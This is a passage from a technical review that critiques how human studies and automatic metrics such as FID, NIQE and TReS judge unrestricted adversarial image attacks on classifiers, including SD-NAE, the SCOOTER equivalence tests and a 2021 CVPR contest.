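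*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) includes the missing control, a comparison with natural photographs, although its generated images are meant to corrupt a classifier's training data rather than fool a trained classifier. Annotators sorted 500 diffusion images and 500 natural photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, without knowing which were synthetic. They classified 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the natural ones correctly. Without the result for natural photographs, a reader might have blamed the generator for the 3.2% error rate on its images.

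An even better control is to pair each altered image with its original. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three members of the research group each labelled 2,629 images that had fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier, along with their clean versions. The altered images came from an attack that limits pixel changes, which researchers usually assume leaves the correct label unchanged. Attacks that generate images from scratch have no original, but a benign image generated from the same starting noise could take its place.

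Human labels are expensive, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validity checks, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, and rejects any image that the network rebuilds badly. Averaged over the tools and collections, the checks' results matched the human labels 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

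This seems too generous, because people considered most of the images valid, and a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 88% of the time by the same averaging. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image, including four Sinvad pictures that people rejected as showing no real object. On handwritten digits, neither check caught any of the images that people had called invalid, and both rejected many readable digits from DeepXplore, a tool whose changes can leave the normally black background slightly grey. Riccio and Tonella attribute these disagreements to the checks testing whether low-level features resemble the training data, while people look for meaning. Neither check is meant to detect a flipped label, since a 5 that has been changed into a clear 3 is still a valid digit.

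### A thousand classes

Asking people what an image shows is much harder with ImageNet. Few people can identify all 1,000 of its categories, many of which are breeds or species, and a text-to-image model may also generate the wrong thing for a category name. Attack papers have therefore used fewer classes or replaced people with another classifier.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, did the first. Their attack keeps Stable Diffusion's starting noise fixed and alters the encoding of one word in the prompt, such as "cat", until the victim gets the picture wrong. An optional penalty keeps the altered word close to the original. The test went as follows:

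1. Choose 100 ImageNet classes at random and generate 100 images of each.
2. Drop every class on which the victim, a ResNet-50, is less than 90% accurate. This left 25.
3. Pick ten with clear meanings by hand, including broccoli, forklift, gorilla and jellyfish.
4. For each class, find 20 starting images that the victim gets right, and run the attack for 20 steps on each.
5. Count a run as a success if an image at any step fools the victim and still shows the intended class to a human judge.

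The attack succeeded in 43.5% of the 200 runs. Lin and colleagues' version of the 2018 GAN attack, which used the more powerful BigGAN, had a 14.0% success rate on the same ten classes. Requiring the intended class makes both rates lower bounds, for the reason given above for digits.

Lin and colleagues served as the human judges, which is a weakness because they knew what each picture should show and wanted the attack to work. The ten classes are also unusually easy, and each run had up to 20 chances to produce one acceptable image. The 43.5% is reasonable evidence that the attack can keep the label, but it isn't an estimate for ImageNet as a whole.

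Later papers are less favourable to SD-NAE. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) describes SD-NAE's images as drifting away from the original class. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found invalid images in nearly half of cases, having tested 466 classes instead of ten. Both judgements also come from researchers with their own attacks to promote, but the larger range of classes probably explains much of the difference.

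Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 rather than people to choose their classes. They discarded a class name if the ResNet-50 misclassified the image Stable Diffusion generated for it, which removed ambiguous names such as "drake" and "black widow". Without this filter, classification accuracy falls to 40%, so an attack that changed nothing could have appeared to succeed 60% of the time. The filter prevents this, but it also removes classes that Stable Diffusion draws correctly and the ResNet-50 gets wrong, and it doesn't check whether the label is still correct after the attack.

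*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses two other substitutes for human labels. It compares each adversarial image with a non-adversarial "exemplar" using LPIPS and MS-SSIM, and it adds a task with broader class names, so confusing two similar species doesn't always count as an error. Both ideas are sensible, but similarity to an exemplar is only indirect evidence about the class, since a small change around a dog's ears and muzzle could matter more to a person than a completely new background.

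That is roughly the kind of change made by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff* (a different group from the one behind AdvDiff). Their attack adjusts several visible attributes at once. To make a classifier call a dog a cat, it can give the dog cat-like fur, a shorter snout and pointed ears. To make a classifier call a female face male, it can strengthen the jawline and thicken the eyebrows. It minimises

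$$L(f(P), y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda_1 L(g(P), y_{\text{source}}) + \lambda_2 \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $P$ is the current estimate of the finished image, $L$ is the classification error, $f$ is the victim, $g$ is a second classifier that should still see the original class, and $w_i$ is the strength of attribute $i$.

SemDiff's success rates are between 94.6% and 100% on faces and animals, but the main text reports no human labels, so these rates are not corrected for flipped images. The second classifier can't provide the correction, because the attack has already optimised the image to satisfy it. Dai and colleagues note that some of the dogs' ears come to resemble those of cats. Most of these animals may still be obvious dogs, since the attack penalises large changes, but an attack that borrows features from the target class needs a human check more than most attacks do. The paper reports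 FID, KID and BRISQUE, which cannot replace a human check.

### Recognisable images that look fake

Even a perfect score for label preservation would not show that the images look realistic. Riccio and Tonella note that an altered picture of a dog can be recognisable and still look extremely unrealistic. One of their tools, DeepJanus, turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines. Where the workers agreed, they still accepted 61% of these as house numbers.

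Lin and colleagues ran into the same problem when they counted successes for the GAN attack. They admit that some of the images they accepted don't look very natural. For their own attack, they looked at the broccoli pictures and found that 8 of 100 (8%) looked unnatural before the attack and 24 of 400 (6%) did during it. The attack doesn't seem to have made the pictures look less natural, but this result covers only broccoli, and Lin and colleagues judged the pictures themselves.

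Song and colleagues put the two questions to Mechanical Turk workers separately. In the second test, a worker saw an adversarial digit next to a randomly chosen real one and had to pick out the synthetic image. Guessing would give 50%. The table also gives the results for the noise attack of matched strength:

| Classifier under attack | Workers picked out the GAN image | Workers picked out the noisy image |
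| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker certified classifier | 76.8% | 92.9% |
| Stronger certified classifier | 78.2% | 87.6% |

Workers found the GAN digits harder to spot than the noisy ones, but they still identified the fake correctly in 76.8% of pairs. If they guessed whenever they didn't notice the fake, they noticed it in about 54% of pairs, since $0.536 + 0.464/2 = 0.768$. By the same calculation, they noticed the noisy digits in 86% of pairs.

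The test had no pairs with benign output, so the workers may have noticed flaws that the GAN leaves in all its digits. The attack on the stronger classifier kept the intended digit in 88.8% of images, but workers could still pick out the synthetic image 78.2% of the time. By contrast, many of Sinvad's house numbers looked real but showed the wrong digit.

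## People asked whether an image is real or altered

Researchers have measured realism or imperceptibility by asking people to choose between two images, judge whether a single image is real or fake, or rate it on a scale. Some studies show the images only briefly. The format affects how people answer and how readers should interpret the score.

### Question formats

In a forced choice, such as Song and colleagues' paired test of digits, people decide which of two images is real. They must pick one even if both look fake, so differences in how strict people are matter less. But their choice shows only which image looks more real.

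Judging one image at a time is closer to what a guard or content moderator does. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduces two such tests for ordinary GAN images. In the untimed test, each person labels 50 generated images and 50 photographs as real or fake, knowing that half are fake. The score is the share of wrong answers, so 50% means people do no better than chance. In the timed test, each image appears for 0.1 to 1 second, followed by noise patterns to prevent afterimages. The exposure shortens after correct answers and lengthens after wrong ones, until it settles near the time at which people answer about 75% correctly.

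Zhou and colleagues recruited 30 people for each test of each generator. These are the results for small pictures of faces:

| Generator | Exposure people needed | Generated faces called real | Photographs called fake | All wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WGAN-GP | About 100 ms | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| BEGAN | About 100 ms | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| ProGAN | 364 ms | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% |
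| StyleGAN | 439 ms | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% |

People called 62.2% of StyleGAN's faces and 60.7% of the photographs real, so the two were about equally convincing. As the generated faces improved, people also made more mistakes on the photographs. The timed test cost about $360 per generator, compared with $60 for the untimed one. It couldn't separate the two worst generators because people spotted fakes from both at the shortest exposure.

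A yes-or-no test is hard to interpret without results for clean images. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests noise-limited attacks on models that take both images and text. People flagged 42% of the attacked images as perturbed at the larger noise limit and 27.4% at the smaller one. The 42% rate would mean the attack was often visible if people flagged only 5% of clean images, but invisible if they flagged 42% of those too. Accuracy on clean images fell at the smaller limit, much as it did for photographs in Zhou and colleagues' study.

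In the same paper's comparison of four attacks, ten participants each saw 40 images and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They were told that half were perturbed, but all 40 were. They selected 84% of the images from the most visible attack and only about 30% from each of the two least visible. Because participants had to select half the images, the 30% shows only that images from the other attacks looked more perturbed.

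Ratings on a scale also record how sure people are. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each image for two seconds and then had ten seconds to score its artefacts from 1 to 5. Each person rated 25 originals and 25 images from each of three attacks. The originals are essential for comparison here too, because no score on the scale corresponds to guessing and some people rate everything harshly.

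### Pairs shown for three seconds

Bhattad and colleagues tested their colour and texture attacks by showing workers an adversarial image and a clean one for three seconds. Workers then had to choose the more realistic image. At least ten workers judged each pair. The researchers limited each worker to five rounds and ignored anyone who finished in under 30 seconds.

The score is how often people chose the adversarial image, so 0.5 means they couldn't tell. Versions of the colour attack scored between 0.427 and 0.476, and versions of the texture attack between 0.406 and 0.433. Bhattad and colleagues conclude that workers had a hard time distinguishing the images. That is fair, but they also call the attacks imperceptible, which goes too far. With 600 pairs and at least ten judgements of each, the standard error is about 0.006, so even 0.476 is nearly four standard errors below chance. (This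 treats the judgements as independent, which they aren't quite.)

A larger problem is that workers often seem to have compared different photographs. Each attack had 200 adversarial images and 200 originals but 600 unique pairs, so at least 400 of the pairs were mismatched. Workers also favoured some subjects over others. For an attack that adds only faint noise, they chose the adversarial image 75% of the time when it showed a merganser, a kind of duck, and 27% of the time when it showed a photocopier. A preference for certain subjects could affect the choice only if the two images in a pair came from different photographs.

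Choices based on the subject pull the average towards 0.5. If workers choose by subject in 80% of pairs and spot the edit every time in the other 20%, the attack still scores $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$, although its edits are obvious to anyone who looks for them. The results for heavy noise also suggest that the test was insensitive. When Bhattad and colleagues let the noise change some colour values by about a third of the full range, workers still chose the noisy image in 33% of pairs.

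The test does support the weaker claim that the size of the largest pixel change is a poor guide to what people notice. The colour attack made even larger changes to individual pixels, up to about half the range, yet people chose its images more often than the noisy ones.

### Attacked images beside their originals

Annotators in a 2021 contest at CVPR, a computer vision conference, could compare every attacked image directly with its original. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, ran the finalists' attacks on 5,000 private photographs and had five people rate each image that fooled the target models. A majority vote decided whether the meaning had changed. The annotators also chose one of five quality levels, from nearly the same as the original to barely identifiable. The final score was

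$$S = \sum_{\hat{x}\text{ fools the models}} S_s(\hat{x}) \times \frac{S_q(\hat{x})}{5}$$

where $S_s$ is 1 if the image kept its meaning and 0 if it didn't, and $S_q$ is its average quality rating. The paper numbers the best level 1, but the formula rewards higher ratings, so the organisers presumably reversed the numbers before adding them up.

This formula gives credit only to images that both fool the models and keep their meaning, which most attack papers don't measure. The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. Its images averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, but images whose meaning had changed counted as zero, so readers can't tell whether most were mediocre or whether good ones were mixed with failures.

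The total also doesn't always show why a team did well. The organisers credit the second-placed team's visual quality, but the winners' figures imply that its average for quality was no higher than 2.3. To reach its total of 2,114, the team must have fooled the models on at least about 92% of the photographs, compared with about 78% for the winner.

The quality levels combine similarity to the original with how easily people can identify the object, so a crude edit that leaves the object clear could still get a good rating. They don't measure whether someone without the original would think the picture was a photograph.

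Despite the contest's name, at least three of the top five teams limited the change to each pixel. The winners, who describe their method in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), tried increasing amounts of noise on each photograph and stopped once the altered image fooled a separate set of classifiers.

### Naturalness ratings for physical attacks

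Physical attacks change objects rather than image files, for example by putting a pattern on a car so that a camera system misreads it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 48 such attacks. Of the 20 papers that emphasised how natural or stealthy their attack was, 11 reported no experiment to support this and only five used human studies.

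The study used 2,688 images of cars made in a driving simulator, with five attacks and two harmless controls. The 126 participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. Plain cars averaged 3.93, while the attacks averaged between 2.13 and 2.77.

The second control, a car with a harmless painting on it, averaged 2.85. The best attack scored 1.16 points below the plain car but only 0.08 below the painted one, so most of that 1.16-point drop may come from having any picture at all on the car.

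Changing viewing conditions such as distance, lighting and angle raised naturalness by up to about 35%, and cars looked more natural from further away. The UPC attack scored higher overall than the AdvCam attack, but the order reversed at some angles and at a distance of ten metres, so testing from only one view could have given the wrong overall ranking.

Participants gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make patterns look more natural by steering people's gaze elsewhere. The correlation doesn't establish that this would work, because a pattern's oddness may be what attracts attention. DAS, an attack designed to avoid human attention, didn't produce a distinctive gaze pattern and had the second-lowest rating.

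### SCOOTER's design

SCOOTER puts more safeguards around its ratings than the earlier studies of unrestricted attacks. Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid about £9 an hour. Each experiment tested one attack with its own group of participants, who went through these steps:

1. **Colour vision.** They identified digits in five test patterns, one of which contained no digit. One mistake ended the study, because many attacks work by changing colours.
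2. **Comprehension.** They read an explanation of what counts as modified, then picked the modified image from each of six pairs and had to get at least five right. The researchers had edited these images by hand, so the check didn't train people to recognise one attack.
3. **Rating.** They rated 50 clean images and 50 successful attacked ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with no time limit. The images were random samples, so a person might never see both versions of the same photograph.
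4. **Attention.** Six more images were mixed in with these. Three were badly corrupted, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more.

Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour check, 16 failed the comprehension check and five failed the attention checks. Another 16 quit early, never started or had technical problems, so 74 remained. The first six experiments had 346 participants in total, who gave 17,300 ratings to clean images and 17,300 to attacked ones.

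The attention checks are especially important in a study of imperceptibility because participants who click at random give clean and attacked images the same average rating, which makes an attack look imperceptible.

The clean images were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the victim model classified correctly with high confidence. Fazlija and colleagues removed pictures with several recognisable objects, and replaced or cropped those with watermarks, filters or other visible edits. The victim model was a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples to resist small pixel changes.

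### Why no significant difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two averages are equal and looks for evidence against that assumption. A p-value above 0.05 means the evidence is too weak to reject equality, but it doesn't show that the averages are equal.

Suppose people rate an attack's images 0.5 points below clean ones on average, and a small study finds exactly that gap with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.3 to 1.3, includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes gaps of more than a full point. A study with fewer participants is more likely to miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't prove that an attack is imperceptible.

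Fazlija and colleagues instead use two one-sided tests, known as TOST, which start from the assumption that the averages differ by more than an acceptable margin. Let $D$ be the average rating of clean images minus that of attacked ones, and let $SE$ be its standard error. With a margin of 0.2, the test statistics are

$$t_L = \frac{D+0.2}{SE}, \qquad t_U = \frac{D-0.2}{SE}$$

A large positive $t_L$ is evidence that attacked images aren't rated more than 0.2 above clean ones, and a large negative $t_U$ is evidence that they aren't rated more than 0.2 below. The attack passes only if both results are significant, which in a large sample at the 5% level requires $t_L$ above about 1.65 and $t_U$ below about −1.65.

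An attack with a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.06 would pass, with $t_L = 4.2$ and $t_U = -2.5$. The attack in the small study would fail, because $t_U = (0.5-0.2)/0.4 = 0.75$. It would fail even with an observed gap of zero, because $t_U$ would be only −0.5. A small study therefore makes it harder to claim imperceptibility.

$D$ and $SE$ come from a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for differences in how strict people are and how strange the pictures look. This was necessary because each person rated a different random sample.

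### Ratings of seven attacks

SemanticAdv, Bhattad and colleagues' cAdv, and Natural Color Fool recolour photographs. SemanticAdv shifts hue and saturation, while Natural Color Fool gives each region colours that are realistic for that kind of region. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. AdvPP samples images that should fool the victim model while staying close to the original's meaning.

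Fazlija and colleagues later added a seventh study, which tested GA-DMI-FSA on 50 new participants. This attack comes from the same project as the winning entry in the 2021 contest. It builds each image against other classifiers, without using the victim classifier, and relies on the image also fooling the victim.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Attacked images | Clean images | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
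| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.984 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.593 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.716 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.386 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.870 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.518 | 0.487 | 1.006 |

All seven attacks fail the equivalence test. AdvPP came closest of the original six, with a gap of $0.587 - (-0.519) = 1.106$. Its $t_U$ is $0.906/SE$, which is positive for any standard error, but passing requires a clearly negative value. Recruiting more people wouldn't help unless the gap fell to less than a fifth of its current size. AdvPP passes the other half of the test, which only rules out its images being rated well above clean photographs.

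AdvPP's average of −0.519 is about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified", so its images often left people in doubt. But it fooled the victim model on only 241 of the 2,966 photographs. GA-DMI-FSA had a slightly smaller gap but fooled the model on 108. Natural Color Fool had by far the highest success rate and the largest gap.

Fazlija and colleagues' results suggest that attacks that fool the victim more often are also easier for people to notice, although the paper concludes that success and imperceptibility don't correlate. Across the seven attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and the size of the gap is about 0.8. Seven attacks is a small sample, but one would expect this trade-off if larger edits fool the victim more often.

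Newer attacks weren't always harder to spot. SemanticAdv, the simplest of the seven, had a smaller gap than cAdv, Natural Color Fool and DiffAttack. These participants found cAdv more obvious than SemanticAdv, although Bhattad and colleagues, who developed cAdv, had dismissed SemanticAdv's images as easy for people to distinguish.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The original paper says that six failed equivalence tests are significant evidence against imperceptibility. Strictly, this is the mistake that TOST is supposed to prevent, because failing to prove equivalence doesn't prove a difference. In the seventh study, for example, the published p-values imply a standard error of at least about 0.2, so large that even an observed gap of zero would have failed the test.

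The conclusion is still right because the gaps are so large. A p-value near 1 in the test for an upper limit means the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would be highly significant. For GA-DMI-FSA, the reverse p-value is about 0.00015.

The justification for the 0.2 margin is weaker than it looks, although this doesn't affect the result. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 from the participants in the first three experiments and recorded how much the average rating of clean images varied. The widest range was 0.748 to 1.114, around an average of 0.921, so they chose a margin of 0.2. The range measures variation between groups of raters, not the smallest difference that matters to people.

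The samples of 50 were also drawn from pools of only 61 to 74 people, so they overlapped heavily and the averages look more stable than they are. Correcting for the overlap roughly doubles their typical variation, from about 0.03 to 0.06. But every gap is above 1, so an attack would pass only if the margin were at least one point on the five-point scale.

The study encouraged people to look for changes, although the researchers say their templates avoid priming. They advertised it under the title "How good are you at detecting modified images?", warned people in the instructions about strange colours and unusually sharp edges, and used a leaderboard to reward correct answers. AdvPP tends to sharpen edges slightly, so the instructions described one sign of that attack. Excluding attention checks, half of the images in the main task were attacked, far more than anyone would expect to see in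 ordinary use.

People who aren't looking for changes would probably notice fewer of them. Asking whether an image has been altered is therefore a reasonable test of imperceptibility, where changes should go unnoticed even when people look closely, but it is much less informative about casual viewing. It is also stricter than asking whether an image looks realistic. Greyscale pictures and pictures with social media filters count as modified under the instructions, so a recoloured photograph can fail even if nobody would find it suspicious online.

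Differences in procedure may partly explain why two studies of cAdv got different results. Bhattad and colleagues' workers chose images from one version of cAdv over photographs 47.3% of the time, close to chance. Fazlija and colleagues appear to have used similar settings, but their participants gave the images an average rating of −1.674. Those participants had no time limit, knew what kinds of edit to look for, and saw no competing photograph whose subject could influence their answers. The two studies also attacked different models.

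cAdv fooled ordinary classifiers more than 99% of the time in Bhattad and colleagues' tests, but it fooled the robust model used here only 30.8% of the time. A model that is harder to fool can require larger edits, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their cAdv and Natural Color Fool images look worse than the examples in the original papers. They also suggest that those papers may have chosen flattering examples. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 might get better ratings.

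To check whether the choice of victim model mattered, the researchers tested the same images on four ordinary classifiers. The number of classifiers an image fooled had almost no relation to its rating, with rank correlations between −0.16 and 0.08. They take this as a sign that the result isn't specific to one victim. But the test covered only the first six attacks, and every image had been made to fool the robust model, so it can't show what those attacks would have produced against an easier victim.

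The victim classifier is unlikely to explain everything. At the settings used here, ACA takes ten optimisation steps and DiffAttack takes 30, whichever classifier they attack, so a robust classifier should enlarge their edits less than those of an attack that runs until it succeeds. ACA's images were also often only loosely related to the originals, with abstract objects and less detailed backgrounds.

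The study also lacks a control like Li and colleagues' painted car, such as people's ratings of photographs put through the same diffusion or recolouring model without an adversarial aim.

The participants' median age was 29, compared with 40 across the richer countries in the OECD. South Africans were overrepresented. Younger people may be more familiar with edited images. Ratings varied with age, but no age group's average ratings supported the claim that the alterations were imperceptible. Men and women gave similar ratings.

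The checks also selected people who were fairly good at spotting edits. Fazlija and colleagues partly tested the effect of this selection by adding to the cAdv experiment seven people who had got only four of the six comprehension pairs right. The gap fell from 2.59 to 2.54. Stricter filters for inattention also made little difference, so neither the exact cut-offs nor a few careless people explain gaps of this size.

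Clean images scored lower when they were shown beside subtler attacks. They averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the first six experiments, but only 0.715 beside ACA's images and 0.587 beside AdvPP's. In the seventh study, they averaged 0.487. The drop for AdvPP is much too large for ordinary variation between groups of 50 to explain, even after correcting for the overlap. People also spent over eight seconds on each image in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, compared with about six or seven in the others.

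This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people doubted more real photographs of faces as the generated ones improved. People can easily tell which images are untouched when the other half are luridly recoloured, but when the edits are subtle, an odd shadow in an untouched photograph also looks suspicious.

As a result, a subtle attack narrows the gap between the clean and adversarial averages by shifting both. If AdvPP's images were compared with the clean average from the Natural Color Fool experiment, the gap would be 1.55 instead of 1.11. The equivalence test should use 1.11 because the same people rated both sets of images. Researchers can't reuse clean ratings from another study, and they should be cautious about ranking attacks with similar gaps, such as SemanticAdv and ACA.

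**Single images.** An attack can fail a test on average ratings even if some of its images fool people. AdvPP's 241 images received about ten ratings each, and some may have looked as real as clean photographs. An attacker who needs only one image could make many and keep the most convincing. An attack could also pass the test even if a few of its images look fake. For example, in a large enough sample, it could pass with an average gap of 0.1 if people rated 29 out of 30 images the same as clean ones and the last one three points lower.

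### What would change for from-scratch images

Images generated from scratch have no original, so SCOOTER would need a new point of comparison to test them. Participants would have to judge whether a picture is a photograph or computer-generated, as they did in the study by Zhou and colleagues. They would also have to answer a separate question about what the picture shows.

Generated images may fail a comparison with photographs even without an attack. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of BigGAN, people judged 28.1% of one version's images of libraries to be photographs, but only 3.3% of its images of baseball players. After an attack on that generator, its images of baseball players would probably fail an equivalence test against photographs, whether or not the attack had made them less realistic. Newer generators should do better, but the problem remains wherever people can recognise their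 ordinary images as generated.

A study could solve this by mixing photographs, benign output and attacked images in the same session. If photographs averaged 1.0, benign output 0.3 and attacked images 0.2, the attacked images would fail against photographs, with a gap of 0.8. With a large enough sample, they could pass against benign output, where the gap is 0.1. That would mean the generator's images look artificial but the attack makes them little worse.

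The researchers would also have to match the images' size, sharpness and compression. Otherwise, participants who see ImageNet's low-resolution photographs might learn to label every sharp picture as generated. SCOOTER mostly avoids this problem because its attacked images are made from the same collection as its clean ones.

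## Where the measures disagree on the same images

Different measures often rank attacks differently on the same images, though attack papers usually list several side by side as if each one supported the others. In the one large comparison with human ratings, a standard distance measure ranks six attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order.

### FID against scores for single images

Chen and colleagues, whose 2026 paper reports ten automatic scores, compared their query-based attack with five earlier diffusion attacks. The earlier attacks are transfer-based, which means that the attacker builds each image against a different classifier and hopes that it also fools the victim. APA-SG and APA-GC are two versions of one attack that combines gradients from several denoising steps. Lower is better in every column except TOPIQ:

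| Images | FID | NIQE | BRISQUE | LPIPS | TOPIQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | 57.8 | 5.64 | 17.58 | – | – |
| ACA | 64.8 | 7.52 | 26.47 | 0.386 | 0.352 |
| APA-SG | 65.2 | 6.16 | 26.90 | 0.250 | 0.433 |
| DiffAttack | 65.4 | 5.83 | 18.00 | 0.143 | 0.613 |
| NatADiff | 66.1 | 6.74 | 18.06 | No original | No original |
| APA-GC | 72.0 | 5.50 | 24.40 | 0.220 | 0.481 |

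Of the five attacks, ACA has the best FID and the worst NIQE. APA-GC has the worst FID, but its images score better on NIQE than untouched photographs do. NIQE and BRISQUE also disagree, although both use pixel statistics. APA-GC's images score almost 7 points worse than the photographs on BRISQUE.

ACA's lead on FID is too small to mean much, since the first three attacks are within 0.6 points of each other. More importantly, FID barely separates attacks that differ widely on other scores. ACA's LPIPS is 2.7 times DiffAttack's, and ACA is the worst of the four editing attacks on all seven full-reference scores.

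The example images in Chen and colleagues' paper may explain the disagreement. ACA redraws the scenes around a van, a tank and a motorcyclist. Replacing one plausible street with another hardly changes the set as a whole, but it worsens every comparison with an original. The two APA attacks keep the layout and add visible damage, such as a distorted brick wall and scribble-like patterns on a racetrack. Scribbles could shift Inception's features while also adding fine texture, which NIQE can score as better than a soft photograph. This explanation for APA-GC is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't discuss the conflict.

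An attack's images can rate better or worse than real photographs depending on which no-reference score is used. In the 2023 ACA paper, ACA's images beat the photographs on all five learned scores, but here they do much worse than the photographs on NIQE and BRISQUE. Both papers appear to use the same 1,000 photographs, although they ran the attack against different sets of classifiers.

Chen and colleagues' own attack provides a cleaner test, because they changed one setting and kept the rest fixed. The setting controls how strongly each denoising step moves towards the class that the victim currently ranks second. For Latent-Square, one of six versions of the attack, the strongest setting had these effects:

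| Score | No guidance | Strongest guidance | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FID | 58.9 | 66.3 | Worse |
| SSIM | 0.693 | 0.644 | Worse |
| BRISQUE | 16.68 | 17.36 | Worse |
| NIQE | 5.54 | 5.39 | Better |

At the smaller query budget, NIQE improved in five of the six versions, while all seven full-reference scores got worse in all six. A researcher who tuned this attack by NIQE alone would usually choose the setting that changes the photograph most.

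Chen and colleagues conclude that their attacks preserve the statistics of natural images, because their NIQE and BRISQUE scores are close to those of clean photographs. This is a little generous for the Latent-Bandits version, whose NIQE of 4.90 is 0.74 below the photographs' score, while DiffAttack's is only 0.19 above it. A score well below the photographs' is also a difference if the aim is to blend in with them.

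### Noise that scores above a diffusion attack

Dai and colleagues compared AdvDiff with AutoAttack, a standard set of noise attacks, which they limited to changes of 8/255. They ran both AutoAttack and DiffAttack on images from their own diffusion model, so neither attack had better pictures to start from. Lower is better for FID, LPIPS and BRISQUE, and higher is better for SSIM and TReS:

| Attack | TReS | BRISQUE | FID | SSIM | LPIPS |
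| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvDiff | 82.1 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| GAN attack on BigGAN | 80.3 | 19.4 | 25.4 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| AdvDiff with any wrong label | 76.8 | 16.2 | 22.8 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| AdvDiffuser | 75.6 | 18.9 | 26.8 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| AutoAttack | 69.8 | 34.4 | 26.5 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | 67.8 | 22.6 | 20.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Dai and colleagues write that AutoAttack's images are much worse than those from unrestricted attacks. The BRISQUE scores support this, but AutoAttack scores better than DiffAttack on TReS and slightly better than AdvDiffuser on FID. The version of AdvDiff that accepts any wrong label scores better on BRISQUE than the version that aims for a chosen one, but worse on the other four measures.

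BRISQUE is probably more reliable than TReS for AutoAttack, because noise was one of the five kinds of damage in BRISQUE's training data. Its score for DiffAttack is harder to interpret. The training data also included blur, which resembles the over-smooth textures that DiffAttack can produce, but it included nothing close to DiffAttack's other faults, such as distorted writing. Without human ratings of these images, nobody can tell which measure is right about the two attacks.

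AutoAttack's LPIPS and SSIM look wrong for a comparison between each altered image and its original. Random noise of 8 levels lowers SSIM most on a completely flat patch, and even there SSIM is about 0.48. Noise designed to cancel the existing texture could lower it further, but an average of 0.21 is very hard to reach. AutoAttack's two values are close to the LPIPS of 0.738 and SSIM of 0.179 that Chen and colleagues got for NatADiff by comparing different images of the same class. Dai and colleagues may therefore have compared AutoAttack's images with something other than the originals.

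In an appendix, Dai and colleagues also scored GA-FSA, an attack by the winners of the 2021 CVPR contest. Its FID of 70.6, BRISQUE of 50.8 and TReS of 58.4 are worse than any in the table above. But people in the seventh SCOOTER study rated images from a closely related attack, GA-DMI-FSA, and the gap between the ratings of those images and of clean photographs was less than half of DiffAttack's. The two results come from different images. Dai and colleagues' version fooled its target model 99.9% of the time and the SCOOTER version only 3.6%, so Dai and colleagues' version probably changed the images more. A fair comparison of the measures would need automatic scores and human ratings for the same images.

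### Six attacks ranked by people and by formulas

Fazlija and colleagues made that comparison for the first six attacks in SCOOTER. They calculated eight automatic measures, seven of which compare sets of images using features from DINOv2:

- **Fréchet distance and kernel distance** use the formulas of FID and KID.
- **Sliced Wasserstein distance** compares the two sets of features along many separate directions.
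- **Precision and recall** work as they do with Inception features, but with neighbourhoods that reach the fifth-nearest image.
- **Density** is based on how many photographs' neighbourhoods each attacked image falls into.
- **Coverage** is the share of photographs with at least one attacked image in their neighbourhood.

The eighth measure is TOPIQ, averaged over all the images. For a combined score, the best attack on each measure gets five points, the next gets four, and so on down to zero. The table lists the attacks from the highest human rating to the lowest. The last column multiplies each success rate by the 2,966 photographs attacked:

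| Attack | People's mean rating | Combined score | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | TOPIQ | Successful images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvPP | −0.519 | 17 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 241 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.063 | 21 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 422 |
| ACA | −1.155 | 11 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 1,270 |
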